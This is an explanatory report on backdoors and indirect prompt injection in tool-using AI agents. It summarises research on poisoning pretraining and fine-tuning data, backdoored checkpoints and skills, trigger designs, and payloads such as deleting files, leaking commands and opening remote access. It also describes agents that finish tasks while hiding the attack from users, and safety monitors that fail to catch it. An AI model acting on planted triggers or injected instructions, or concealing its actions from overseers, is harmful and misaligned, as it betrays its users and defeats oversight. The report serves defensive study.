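# Security, compliance and liability risks of model backdoors and prompt injection in tool-using AI agents

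## How a tool-using agent works and where its behaviour can be changed

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with software that can carry out its outputs as actions. While a chatbot only returns text, an agent can send an email, change a file or enter a payment itself. Companies now use agents for programming, customer support and office administration. Many of these jobs require the agent to read material from outside the company, such as web pages and incoming mail.

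Attackers can turn such an agent against its user in two ways. One is a backdoor, where someone tampers with the model before the company installs it so that a hidden condition later triggers behaviour nobody at the company asked for. The other is prompt injection, where someone leaves the model alone and plants instructions in a document or web page that the agent will read while working. The two attacks require different defences, and after a loss they raise different questions about who should have prevented it.

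### A fictional invoice agent

A hypothetical wholesaler of catering equipment receives several hundred supplier invoices a month, nearly all as PDF attachments. Its developers want to keep financial data on the company's own servers, so they download a checkpoint (a saved set of model weights that others can run or train further) from a public hub. The uploader, whom they know only by an account name, has fine-tuned the model (trained it further on a smaller, specialised set of examples) to read documents and use tools. The developers train it a little more on the company's past invoices and connect it to five tools. These let the agent read the accounts inbox and its attachments, look up supplier records with their bank details, search the web, send mail from the accounts address, and prepare payments, which a clerk releases in a batch each afternoon.

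This set-up is fairly ordinary. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a study of backdoors in programming agents, notes that models with downloadable weights have become competitive at tool use, which makes it practical to run an agent locally and to replace its model with a version that a stranger has fine-tuned.

### The agent loop

The clerk asks the invoice agent to process the day's invoices. The harness, which is the software around the model, assembles the context, meaning all the text the model will receive at this step. Here, that text is a system prompt with the company's standing instructions, a description of each tool, and the clerk's request. The model then either writes a message to the clerk, which ends the turn, or emits a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and the values to run it with. If the model requests the newest unread email, the harness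 runs that request under its own login, gets back the text of a PDF, and adds it to the context. The model runs again on the longer context. It may then request the supplier's record, then a payment entry, and so on until it reports to the clerk that fourteen payments are waiting for release.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and two details matter for security. Each new prompt repeats the entire previous one and adds the latest tool call and its result at the end. Text that enters the context early therefore stays there for many steps, unless the history grows so long that Codex replaces it with a shorter version. Codex also runs its own shell commands in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and network connections a program can reach. Tools that the user connects from elsewhere run outside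 this sandbox and have to enforce their own limits.

Syros and colleagues give the loop a simple notation. At step $k$ the model $f$, with weights $\theta$, turns the context $c_k$ into an action $a_k$. If the action is a tool call, an executor $E$ carries it out and returns an observation $o_k$, and both go into the next context:

$$a_k = f_\theta(c_k), \qquad o_k = E(a_k), \qquad c_{k+1} = c_k \oplus (a_k, o_k)$$

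The sign $\oplus$ means "add to the end". If $a_k$ is the call that fetches the email, then $o_k$ is the text of the PDF, and $c_{k+1}$ is everything so far plus the call and that text. The loop stops when $a_k$ is a message rather than a call.

In this scheme, the model produces text and has no direct access to the bank or the inbox. The harness acts on that text with its own permissions, which are often the same as the user's. It runs any tool call in a valid format, including one the model should not have made.

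### Two points of entry

If the harness and the tools are intact, the agent's action depends on the weights $\theta$ and the context $c_k$, apart from randomness in how the model chooses words. An outsider who wants the invoice agent to prepare a false payment must therefore change the weights or the context, or else hack the harness or a tool by conventional means, which can also alter the context. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from an industry body of large AI developers, points out that a compromised tool is both a source of malicious code and a channel for planted instructions, because its output goes straight to the model.

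The weights take their final form before deployment. Poisoning means planting harmful examples in the data that a model learns from. It can produce a backdoor: behaviour that training has put into the model and that stays dormant until a particular condition occurs. That condition is the trigger, and the action or output it brings about is the payload. In the notation of Syros and colleagues, $\tau(x)$ is an input $x$ with the trigger inserted, $\pi(y)$ is the proper output $y$ rewritten into the one the attacker wants, $\theta_0$ stands for the original weights and $\theta^*$ for the poisoned ones. The attacker needs both of these to hold:

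$$f_{\theta^*}(x) \approx f_{\theta_0}(x), \qquad f_{\theta^*}(\tau(x)) = \pi(y)$$

A backdoored model remains as useful as before on ordinary work, so its owner has no reason to suspect it. When an input contains the trigger, the model produces the payload. In an agent, the payload can be a well-formed tool call, which the harness runs like any other.

Researchers judge a backdoor by two rates. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker's intended behaviour occurs. The false activation rate is the share of trigger-free inputs on which the payload appears. An attack success rate is hard to interpret without knowing what was counted, because studies count different things. Syros and colleagues count trials in which the harness executed the payload and the payload had its intended effect, and they report separately how often the model only emitted it. *Malice in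 Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) counts tasks in which the agent carried out the malicious action while the trigger was in its context.

In Syros and colleagues' threat model, an attacker who plants a backdoor in a model's weights publishes the checkpoint and then cannot choose who downloads it or which harness they run it in. The invoice agent is vulnerable to this kind of attack. The company cannot rely on its own further training on clean invoices to remove a backdoor. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) cites research in which backdoors survived fine-tuning by the people who had downloaded the model.

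The context, by contrast, changes at every step, and outsiders write part of it. Anyone who knows the address can send a PDF to the accounts inbox, and anyone can publish a web page that a search might return. Text or images from anyone other than the user and the operator are untrusted content. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that the model reads, and the model follows them against the user's wishes. Security writers also recognise a direct form, in which the attacker is the person typing to the model. Below, "prompt injection" alone means the indirect form, in which the instructions arrive through a document, a page or a tool result. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of an email whose hidden text directs the recipient's email agent to collect sensitive messages and forward them to the attacker. A sound model, meaning one without a backdoor, may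 still be open to prompt injection, because the attack does not require tampering with the model.

### Why a model has no firm boundary between instructions and data

Software engineers have met a similar problem before and largely solved it. Suppose an ordinary program looks up a supplier by pasting the name from an invoice into a database command. A name that contains fragments of SQL, the language of such commands, can then change what the command does. This is SQL injection. The standard remedy is the parameterised query, in which the developer writes the command first and leaves a gap for the name:

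`SELECT account_number FROM suppliers WHERE name = ?`

The program supplies the name separately. The *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a nonprofit foundation for software security, states that with queries written this way, the database always distinguishes code from data, regardless of the input. Whatever name an attacker enters, the database will only compare it with other names.

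A language model has no separate slot for data. The harness partly separates instructions from data before they reach the model. In Codex, as Bolin shows, the messages in the initial prompt carry a role such as system, developer or user, in descending order of priority, and tool results are items of a separate type. But the server then turns the whole list into a single sequence of tokens, the numbered fragments of text on which a model computes, and the labels survive only as part of that sequence. The model calculates a likely next token from all of it, so a sentence in a supplier's PDF enters the calculation in the same way as a sentence from the clerk.

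In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C concludes that current models enforce no security boundary inside a prompt and that prompt injection may well never have the complete fix that SQL injection has. He prefers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a highly privileged program that a less privileged party can induce to use its privileges on that party's behalf. On this view, a designer should assume that the confusion will sometimes happen and limit the consequences.

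Developers train models to respect the labels through instruction-hierarchy training, which teaches a model to obey the user's or operator's instructions over instructions found in data. This training produces only a learned tendency, and there is evidence that the tendency rests partly on the wrong cues. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in each of five role labels and trained a simple classifier to recover the label from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the labels. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. Passages of the model's own reasoning scored 85% as reasoning under the correct labels, 83% with every label removed, and 85% with the entire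 conversation labelled as user input. The scores therefore depended almost entirely on the style of the writing rather than the label. Tests on further models gave similar results, with text phrased like a user's request but labelled as tool output still registering mainly as user text.

Ye and colleagues compared their classifier's readings of internal activations with the agent's behaviour. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out private data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier measured the least confusion about roles to 70% where it measured the most. They conclude that the boundary between roles does not exist in the model's internal representations. The behaviour alone would not support so strong a conclusion, because most of the models they tested ignored standard injections nearly every time. Ye and colleagues attribute this resistance to memorised attack patterns.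 If they are right, the resistance will be weakest against attacks unlike any in the training data.

The problem comes from current model designs and may not be permanent. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) tested nine models and found that none had a dedicated mechanism for separating the two. Neither careful prompting nor fine-tuning produced a model that separated them reliably and remained highly useful. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes a change to the architecture. Standard models convert each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, in the same way for instructions and for data. ASIDE rotates the embeddings of data tokens, so that they differ from those of instructions from the start. Models with this change scored better on separation even without dedicated safety training, but the change does not guarantee separation as a parameterised query does.

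### How the two attacks compare

NIST classifies attacks by what the attacker can control. In poisoning, this is the training data or the model's parameters, while in indirect prompt injection it is outside resources such as documents and web pages. The table starts from that distinction. Its entries on traces are inferred from how the loop works, not measured.

| | Backdoor | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
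| What the attacker must control | Training data or the weights; the trigger must also reach the context later | A document, email, web page or tool result that the agent will read |
| When the attacker acts | Before deployment | During use |
| How long the effect lasts | As long as anyone runs the checkpoint, and possibly after further fine-tuning | As long as the text stays in the context; longer if the agent stores it in memory or reads the source again |
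| What trace it leaves | Nothing legible in the weights; logs may show the tool call and a trigger that looks ordinary | The planted text, in the source and in any log of the full context, followed by the tool call |

Some agents save notes from one task for use in the next. The Frontier Model Forum warns that corrupt information in these notes can shape an agent's actions long after the original source is gone. If the invoice agent kept notes on its suppliers, corrupt information from a PDF it read in March could still affect a payment in June.

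The evidence available after an incident depends on which records the company keeps. David C advises logging enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output along with its tool use. Someone investigating a wrong payment could then search the context for text that reads like an instruction to change a supplier's bank details. Finding such text would suggest prompt injection, but its absence would not prove a backdoor, since models also make mistakes without an attack. Examining the checkpoint would be of little help, because nobody can read weights for hidden behaviour the way an auditor reads source code, and Syros and colleagues know of no established procedure for certifying that a downloaded checkpoint is free of backdoors.

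## How a backdoor gets into a model

The wholesaler's developers know little about how their invoice model was made. An AI company will have started with pretraining, teaching the model to predict the next token across an enormous amount of text, most of it from the public web. Post-training, a series of shorter stages, then turned the model into an assistant that follows requests and calls tools. The uploader fine-tuned it again before publishing the checkpoint. An attacker could have planted a backdoor at any of these stages, but each requires a different kind of access. An attacker who targets pretraining may only need to write on other people's websites, while someone who publishes a checkpoint controls every weight in it.

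### Planting text on the public web

An attacker who targets pretraining needs no access to the developer's systems, but has to get text onto pages that a crawler will copy and that the developer's filters will keep. Earlier research concentrated on a few known sources such as Wikipedia. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, looked instead at the comment sections of ordinary websites. They estimated the chance that a planted comment ends up in training data as a product of three probabilities:

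$$P(\text{included}) = P(\text{injectable}) \times P(\text{captured} \mid \text{injectable}) \times P(\text{kept} \mid \text{captured})$$

An outsider can get text into a model's training data by commenting on a web page, if the comment survives text extraction and filtering. Graf and colleagues scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and detected comments on 3.4% of them. When they inserted comments of their own, the software that reduces a page to plain text preserved 71.9%. Only 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the language and quality filters, which were those used for Dolma 3, an open training corpus. Multiplying the three rates gives about 0.13% of pages, or roughly one in 750. That is twice the share of documents that Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3.

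An attacker who wants $n$ documents in the final corpus has to try about $n/p$ pages, where $p$ is this probability. For 250 documents, that is about 190,000 pages. Most would have no comment section, so the attacker would post on only about 6,500. Graf and colleagues consider such volumes feasible with automated commenting.

Nobody has tested the estimate on live websites. To avoid doing harm, Graf and colleagues replaced comments in archived pages with their own text and ran the result through a single open pipeline. Commercial developers may crawl and filter differently, and a page that displays comments may still block automated posting. Text placed in automated advertisements never reached the corpus, because it loads separately from the page that the crawler saves. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. In one test, this removed gibberish poison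 but preserved about two thirds of the false claims meant to shift a model's beliefs.

### An agent backdoor planted in pretraining

Poison that reaches the corpus must then survive everything the developer does to turn a raw language model into an agent. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) ran this whole process on three models, trained from scratch using the published Qwen3 architecture. The models had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights; 4 billion is written 4B). Each trained on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which was poison. The hypothetical attacker could only add documents to this text and did not know the format in which the finished agent would receive requests.

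Hu and colleagues used no poisoned data in post-training. They first fine-tuned each model on examples of good answers, half of them about terminal commands. They then trained it to prefer safe answers over unsafe ones, and finally used reinforcement learning to reward it for completing terminal tasks that software could check. The resulting agent answers requests with shell commands.

The payload was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can rewrite that script at any time without changing the model again. Hu and colleagues tried two triggers. One was a string that does not occur in ordinary text, so the attacker has to plant it where the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing the name of a particular company, which an employee there might type in a routine request.

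For each trigger, they wrote about 1,000 test requests and drew 32 answers to each. Their headline figure counts a request as a successful attack if the command appears in any of the 32 answers. They justify this by arguing that an agent in use will meet the trigger many times, while the attacker needs to succeed only once. To judge the risk of a single agent run, a company needs the success rate per answer, which they report in an appendix. The table shows both rates after all post-training, averaged over three training runs.

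| Model size | File path: any of 32 tries | File path: per try | Rare string: any of 32 tries | Rare string: per try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7B | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4B | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Success rose with model size for both triggers, although training runs with the same settings differed widely. With the file path, the 1.7B runs ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% in 32 tries. The successes were also uneven across requests. If every request had carried the same 1.8% chance in each try, the rare string would have worked at least once on about 44% of requests:

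$$1 - (1 - 0.018)^{32} \approx 0.44$$

Hu and colleagues measured 10.5%, so the successes must have clustered in certain requests and certain training runs.

The large gap between the two triggers is hard to attribute to the triggers alone, because the payload suited one set of tasks better than the other. Requests with the file path were about setting up software, where a download command is a plausible answer. The rare string appeared in unrelated tasks, from which Hu and colleagues had removed any request to download or install something.

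Suitable tasks alone do not explain the attack. Models trained without poison never produced the command on the test requests. The poisoned models never produced it on a separate set of 300 ordinary terminal tasks, and they produced it in at most 0.06% of answers when the rare-string requests came without the string. These controls did not include setup requests with another company's path, so they are weaker evidence of how precisely the path trigger works. All these rates measure how often the models wrote the command, not how often a harness ran it. A second language model judged a sample of the commands and rated 98.5% of those from the path trigger and 93.7% of those from the rare string as working.

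Clean post-training did not weaken the path backdoor in the 4B model. Its average success rate in 32 tries rose from 30.2% after pretraining to 92.0% after the first fine-tuning stage, which taught the model the format of an agent's requests. The rate was 91.3% and 92.7% after the next two stages. Ordinary testing would not have exposed the backdoor, because the poisoned 4B models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, against 58.3% for the clean one, and were about as good at terminal tasks.

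The backdoor's success depended heavily on how the poisoned documents were worded. Some demonstrated the behaviour in imitation chat transcripts, where a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. Others, which produced the figures above, stated the rule in ordinary technical prose, such as a note about a software change. With demonstrations, the 4B model reached only 3.2% for the file path and 0.0% for the rare string, again in 32 tries. One possible explanation, which Hu and colleagues suggest but did not test separately, is that clean post-training overwrites a habit of responding in a certain way but leaves a learned belief in place. Prose is also harder to filter out of training data, because it is harder to recognise as poison than a chat transcript in the middle of a web page.

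It is unclear how far vulnerability will keep rising with model size. Hu and colleagues expect much larger commercial models to be at least as vulnerable, but the evidence covers only models of up to 4 billion parameters. Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend in models from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Their poison favoured one of two rival brands and made up 0.1% of the training text. After pretraining, it shifted the models' preference by about 19 percentage points at every size. After clean fine-tuning, 7.4 points of this shift remained in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest. This brand preference had no trigger, and most of the poison imitated questions and answers, much like the demonstrations that also did badly in the agent study. Neither study tested the effect of each of these differences separately.

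Hu and colleagues also tested only a fixed command that the model could memorise. It is still unknown whether pretraining poison could produce a payload that adapts to its surroundings, such as a subtle flaw written to fit each program the agent edits. Many developers now add a stage after pretraining that gives more weight to high-quality text, and its effect is also unknown.

### How much poison is enough

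Researchers used to assume that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training text, which would make large models harder to poison because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, using 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They gave each model 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to make it write gibberish after a trigger. To detect the backdoor, they compared the perplexity of the models' writing with and without the trigger. Perplexity is high when text is hard for a language model to predict.

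At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to install the backdoor, but 100 were not. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the attack. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens. Souly and colleagues found much the same in fine-tuning, where they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests whenever a trigger was present. Success depended largely on the number of poisoned examples, regardless of the amount of clean data.

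So far, agents have proved harder to poison with so few documents. Hu and colleagues tried 250 documents in five runs, covering all three model sizes and both triggers, and the command never appeared. The table compares their results for the 4B model with those of Souly and colleagues. The token counts are calculated from average document lengths or from poison rates.

| Backdoor | Poisoned documents | Poisoned tokens | Result |
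|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish, 600M to 13B (Souly and colleagues) | 100 | 170,000 | No success |
| Gibberish, 600M to 13B (Souly and colleagues) | 250 | 420,000 | Success at every size |
| Command after a file path, 4B (Hu and colleagues) | 250 | 50,000 | 0% of requests in 32 tries |
| Command after a rare string, 4B (Hu and colleagues) | 2,500 | 500,000 | 1.4% of requests in 32 tries |
| Command after a rare string, 4B (Hu and colleagues) | 50,000 | 10 million | 0.8% of requests in 32 tries |
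| Command after a rare string, 4B (Hu and colleagues) | about 500,000 | 100 million | 20.0% of requests in 32 tries |

The gibberish documents were about eight times as long as those in the agent study, so comparing document counts alone is misleading. The agent study's 2,500 documents contained roughly as many tokens as the other study's 250, yet the agent backdoor was far weaker. One likely reason is that the agent had more to learn, since it had to reproduce an exact command, in a format that never appeared in the poisoned documents, after three stages of clean training. Souly and colleagues measured their gibberish backdoor during and directly after pretraining, on the same kind of text.

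The 1.4% is 14 out of 1,000 requests in a single training run. Per try, the rate was 0.07%, or about 22 answers in 32,000. The same tasks without the trigger produced no such answers, so the backdoor was probably real, but the rate is too uncertain to rely on. Using twenty times as many documents gave a slightly lower rate, which Hu and colleagues attribute to chance variation between single runs. Their smaller models showed no clear pattern either. A single 1.7B run with 50,000 documents reached 20.8% with the rare string, though its corpus was less than half the size.

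These amounts affect how realistic the attack is. At the rate Graf and colleagues estimated, an attacker relying on web comments would have to try posting on about 1.9 million pages to place 2,500 documents, and on nearly 400 million to place the 500,000 behind the strongest agent results. These figures are rough, since the planted comments averaged under 40 words and the agent study used longer texts. An attacker might also find a more efficient channel. Still, the finding that 250 documents are enough should not be extended to agents that run commands. Hu and colleagues do show that a backdoor in such an agent can survive clean post-training if the corpus contains enough poisoned documents.

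### Supplying fine-tuning examples

A small number of bad examples can make up a meaningful share of a fine-tuning set. The attacker must get them into data the developer trusts, for instance by posing as a data vendor or contributing to a public dataset. For agents, the examples are usually traces, which are step-by-step records of what an agent saw and did.

Boisvert and colleagues tested this on τ-bench, which simulates customer service with tools, and WebArena, a set of tasks in a web browser. The base models had 3 to 8 billion parameters. In the poisoned traces, the agent encountered harmless-looking trigger text and, in its next action, sent the customer's details or the user's request to an outside server. For τ-bench, the clean data were 4,000 successful traces from a retail setting.

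When 5% of the training traces were poisoned, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model leaked the data in 99.7% of tasks where the trigger was present. A 3-billion-parameter version did so in 47.0% of them, and reached 99.7% only when 25% of the traces were poisoned. Neither model leaked anything when the trigger was absent. The backdoor also generalised better to a different kind of task in the larger model. After training on retail traces, 5% of them poisoned, the larger model leaked data in 82.1% of airline tasks, compared with 1.0% for the smaller one.

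More poisoned data did not always make the backdoor stronger. On WebArena, the 7-billion-parameter model's attack success rate was 99.0% with 5% poisoned data but only 39.8% with 50%. Boisvert and colleagues explain that they kept the version of each model that scored best on ordinary tasks, as a real developer would. Other versions from the same training run had an attack success rate of 100%.

They also stress that poisoned models got better at their jobs, which could lead a developer to prefer them. That improvement is relative to the model before fine-tuning. On τ-bench, the original 7-billion-parameter model completed 22.6% of retail tasks, poisoned versions completed between 35.4% and 39.1%, and a version trained only on clean traces completed 41.7%. On WebArena, the clean and poisoned versions scored about the same. The improvement therefore came from fine-tuning, not from the poison.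 A company that only checks whether a new model beats the old one would still see nothing wrong.

### Poisoning the place where examples are collected

An attacker can also corrupt the traces without access to the dataset. Developers often have a strong "teacher" model work through tasks on websites or with tools, record what it does, and train a smaller model on these traces. An attacker who controls a web page or tool that the teacher will use can place a prompt injection there, next to the trigger. The injection makes the teacher carry out the malicious action, and the developer's software records that action as a training example.

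Boisvert and colleagues simulated this with a compromised tool on τ-bench and with hidden page elements on WebArena. About 5% of the τ-bench traces were poisoned, and the model trained on them leaked data in every task that contained the trigger. On WebArena, poisoning 2.3% of the traces produced an attack success rate of 91.7%. The attack depends on a teacher model that follows the injected instructions. A more resistant teacher would presumably produce fewer poisoned traces, but a poisoned share of a few per cent was enough here.

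The wholesaler could expose itself to this attack without downloading anything. If it paid for a large commercial model to process a month of real invoices and trained its own model on the recordings, a supplier's PDF with planted instructions could become a training example.

### Publishing a backdoored checkpoint

An attacker who publishes a checkpoint has the most control over the model. No outside data dilutes the poisoned training data, and the attacker can test the backdoor before release. It is still unclear how well the backdoor survives further training by people who download the model.

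In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), the best-known early evidence of backdoor persistence, Hubinger and colleagues deliberately fine-tuned backdoors into language models, and the backdoors survived clean safety training. This established persistence as a problem in its own right before researchers turned to backdoors that make agents take actions.

Boisvert and colleagues repeated the test with agents. They took models they had fine-tuned on data in which half the examples were poisoned, and trained them again on clean data only. The attack success rate stayed above 90% on τ-bench after as many as 5,000 clean examples, and near 100% on WebArena, while the models improved at their ordinary tasks. Training only a small set of added weights, which takes less computation and leaves the original weights unchanged, had no effect on the backdoor. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the rate was still 100%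 after 1,000 examples.

The τ-bench test used fairly gentle retraining. When Boisvert and colleagues retrained all the weights, they set the learning rate, which controls how far each example moves the weights, to one tenth of the rate that had planted the backdoor. Only 70 of the clean examples came from the airline setting in which they tested the result, and the rest were general examples of tool use. The finding is relevant to a company that fine-tunes on its own invoices, which might well do the same, but it does not rule out that more retraining would work.

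Longer clean training can weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger, until it did so almost every time. They then continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, and the attack success rate slowly fell. How quickly it fell depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier data, but they could not explain the pattern from their three cases. Someone who downloads a checkpoint does not know how the backdoor was planted, so they cannot tell how much clean training would be enough.

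### Defences tested against these routes

Boisvert and colleagues tested whether developers could catch poisoned data by scanning it before training. They used two guardrail models, Llama Firewall and Granite Guardian, which are language models trained to flag unsafe content. Neither flagged any malicious examples in the directly poisoned τ-bench traces. The study gives two conflicting sets of figures for Llama Firewall on the web data, but in both, the model flagged clean traces slightly more often than poisoned ones.

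The same two guardrails did little better when used to monitor the finished agent and stop any task they flagged as unsafe. On τ-bench, the attack's success rate stayed at 100%. On WebArena, Llama Firewall reduced it from 100% to 80.9% for the most heavily poisoned model, and Granite Guardian reduced it to 95.2%. A third tool, Watch the Weights, detects unusual activity inside the model. It caught every attack but also raised an alarm on 97% of harmless τ-bench tasks and all harmless WebArena tasks. Boisvert and colleagues blame a mismatch between the data they used to calibrate it and the tasks the agent later faced.

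Only general-purpose models acting as judges had any real success. On WebArena, GPT-5 mini detected every malicious action with no false alarms, the smaller GPT-5 nano detected 89%, and the full GPT-5 detected only 29%. On τ-bench, none of them was usable. GPT-5 nano detected 87.5% of malicious actions but also flagged 59% of harmless ones, while GPT-5 mini detected no malicious actions and flagged 89% of harmless ones.

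Boisvert and colleagues conclude that a judge needs the context of the whole task, because whether a call to an outside address is malicious depends on what the user asked for. Their instructions to the judges may also have affected the results. They told the WebArena judge to look for exfiltration, the unauthorised transfer of data out of a system, but did not tell the τ-bench judge to do so, even though the payload in both was leaking data. The τ-bench figures may therefore understate how well a judge could perform with better instructions.

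### Hiding a model inside an agent skill

A company can also install a backdoor without changing its main model. Many agents accept skills, which are installable packages that add an ability such as summarising notes or converting a file. A skill contains code and settings, and sometimes a small model of its own. *BADSKILL* (Tie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who publishes a skill that includes a model. The attacker writes the skill's code and trains its model, but cannot change the agent's main model, the harness or the permissions on the user's machine.

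The bundled model is a classifier. The skill breaks each request into named settings, such as an output format, and the classifier checks them for a combination that the attacker has chosen. If the combination is present, the skill runs the payload. Otherwise, it runs its advertised function. Each setting looks ordinary by itself. Combinations of two or three settings worked best, because a single setting was too easily confused with normal use and four or more made the trigger too specific. To make the classifier selective, Tie and colleagues trained it on near misses that matched all but one of the settings.

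One study tested eight base models, from 494 million to 7.1 billion parameters, in a simulated skill environment with eight skills that had a trigger and five controls. Depending on the base model, an average of 97.5% to 99.5% of requests with the trigger combination set off the payload, which for safety only wrote a marker file. Accuracy on other requests, including those that nearly matched the trigger, fell by at most 4.2 percentage points on any skill in the main results. Random typing errors in 10% of the text reduced the attack's success rate to 80.7% for the smallest model.

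The high success rates are less surprising than those for pretraining, because this attacker chooses all of the classifier's training data and can keep adjusting it until the attack works. Tie and colleagues report a 91.7% success rate with 3% poisoned data, but this attacker does not need to keep the proportion that low. More importantly, the condition for the attack is stored in the classifier's weights, where a reviewer of the skill's code cannot read it. The payload is easier to find because, in this design, the skill needs a separate branch of code to carry it out. A careful reviewer could notice that branch without knowing what activates it. Tie and colleagues did not test code review or any other defence.

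## What activates a backdoor and what the agent then does

An attacker who publishes a backdoored checkpoint has to choose its trigger during training, without knowing who will download the model. The trigger affects who can be harmed, when the backdoor activates, and whether the attacker has to do anything more. The table gives invented examples of the main trigger types for the wholesaler's invoice agent.

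| What activates the backdoor | Example for the invoice agent | What the attacker must do after publication |
|---|---|---|
| A string that the attacker plants | An odd reference number in a PDF | Get the string into something the agent reads |
| Ordinary text in the user's environment | The wholesaler's own name in a file path | Nothing, but the attacker must have had this victim in mind during training |
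| The subject of a question | The clerk asks about import duty on ovens | Nothing, if the model attracts users who ask such questions |
| A sequence of observations | A certain word in the clerk's request, then certain text on the next two pages | Influence the request, and know in advance what the pages contain |
| A date | The first invoice run of a new year | Nothing |
| No outside signal | The agent has a tool that runs commands | Nothing |

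A planted string gives the attacker the most control over who is attacked and when. It has to reach the agent the same way a prompt injection does, for example in a PDF sent to the accounts inbox. But the string need not be an instruction, so a filter that looks for instructions may miss it. Most other triggers don't have to be delivered, but the attacker cannot decide later when to use them. They can still single out one organisation if the trigger is text such as a company's name in a file path, which Hu and colleagues used in their pretraining experiment.

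A trigger does not have to be a word or phrase. Syros and colleagues point to MetaBackdoor, an attack that activates when the input exceeds a certain length.

### Kerkoporta: a planted string and an executed command

In Kerkoporta, a programming agent reads the attacker's string during an ordinary task, such as summarising a code repository. The model then outputs a tool call that the attacker chose during training, and the harness runs the call.

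Syros and colleagues built three payloads. The first deletes the project's working files, which ends the task. The second makes the user's shell send every later command to the attacker, and the third opens a connection that lets the attacker control the machine. With the second and third, the agent can still finish the task and report only the result the user asked for.

The researchers planted these backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, two open models small enough to run on ordinary hardware. They built the training data from about 2,400 programming tasks that a larger model had solved in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. In the poisoned examples, the trigger string appeared in a tool result, and the model's next step contained a line of reasoning that acknowledged it, followed by the payload. Each poisoned example had a matching clean example without the trigger or payload,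 to stop the model from learning to produce the payload after any similar tool result.

The main test used five open-source repositories that were not used in training, with the string planted either as a file name or inside a file. In each repository, the agent ran one ordinary task 20 times with the string and 20 times without it. The table shows average success rates in Claude Code. The poison rate is the number of poisoned examples as a percentage of the number of clean tasks. Each poisoned example also had a clean twin in the training set, so a rate of 50% means that about a quarter of the full set was poisoned.

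| Payload | 4B, 25% poison rate | 4B, 50% poison rate | 9B, 25% poison rate | 9B, 50% poison rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete working files | 63.4% | 84.4% | 49.2% | 94.0% |
| Leak later commands | 32.7% | 94.8% | 58.4% | 84.1% |
| Open remote access | 44.3% | 89.7% | 57.9% | 89.0% |

On unseen tasks from the same collection as the training data, the backdoor's success rate was between 85.9% and 100% at both poison rates. The higher rate mainly helped the backdoor work in unfamiliar repositories. An attacker who tested only on tasks from the training collection would overestimate how well the backdoor worked at the lower rate.

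These percentages exclude runs in which the agent never encountered the string. For the 4B model with the command-leaking payload and the higher poison rate, the agent encountered the string in 90 of 100 runs, and the attack succeeded in 85. The 94.8% in the table is the average of the five repositories' success rates, counting only runs in which the agent encountered the string. In practice, an attack also depends on the agent opening a file that contains the string.

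False activations were rare. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model, payload and poison rate, the payload never appeared without the string. The exception was the 9B model with the remote-access payload at the higher poison rate. It produced the payload in 5% of clean runs, all of them in one of the five repositories, where 5 of 20 clean runs were affected. Each combination had only 100 clean runs, so the true rate could be up to about 3% even where the measured rate was zero.

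#### The role of visible reasoning

When Syros and colleagues removed the line of reasoning that acknowledged the trigger and the later line that acknowledged the payload from the poisoned examples, the command-leaking attack almost stopped working in new repositories. Its success rate fell from 94.8% to 1.0% for the 4B model and from 84.1% to 0.0% for the 9B model. On familiar tasks, the attack still succeeded 60.9% of the time with the 9B model, but only 1.6% of the time with the 4B model.

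With this training method, a model whose backdoor works in new settings also learns to mention the trigger in its reasoning, where a reviewer could notice it. Other methods may avoid this. Syros and colleagues cite work by Severi and colleagues (2026), who trained a model to produce an attacker's chosen outputs while its visible reasoning looked harmless.

#### Recovering the model's usefulness

Planting the backdoor made both models worse at programming, so the researchers added a short phase of reinforcement learning on clean tasks. The table shows the success rate of the command-leaking attack and average scores on two benchmarks. These are SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real GitHub issues, and TerminalBench-Lite, which consists of tasks in a terminal.

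| Model and stage | TerminalBench-Lite | SWE-bench Verified | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, original | 31.0% | 42.9% | n/a |
| 4B, backdoored | 24.1% | 38.1% | 94.8% |
| 4B, after 12 steps of reinforcement learning | 35.6% | 40.9% | 96.2% |
| 9B, original | 40.9% | 54.3% | n/a |
| 9B, backdoored | 35.8% | 47.4% | 84.1% |
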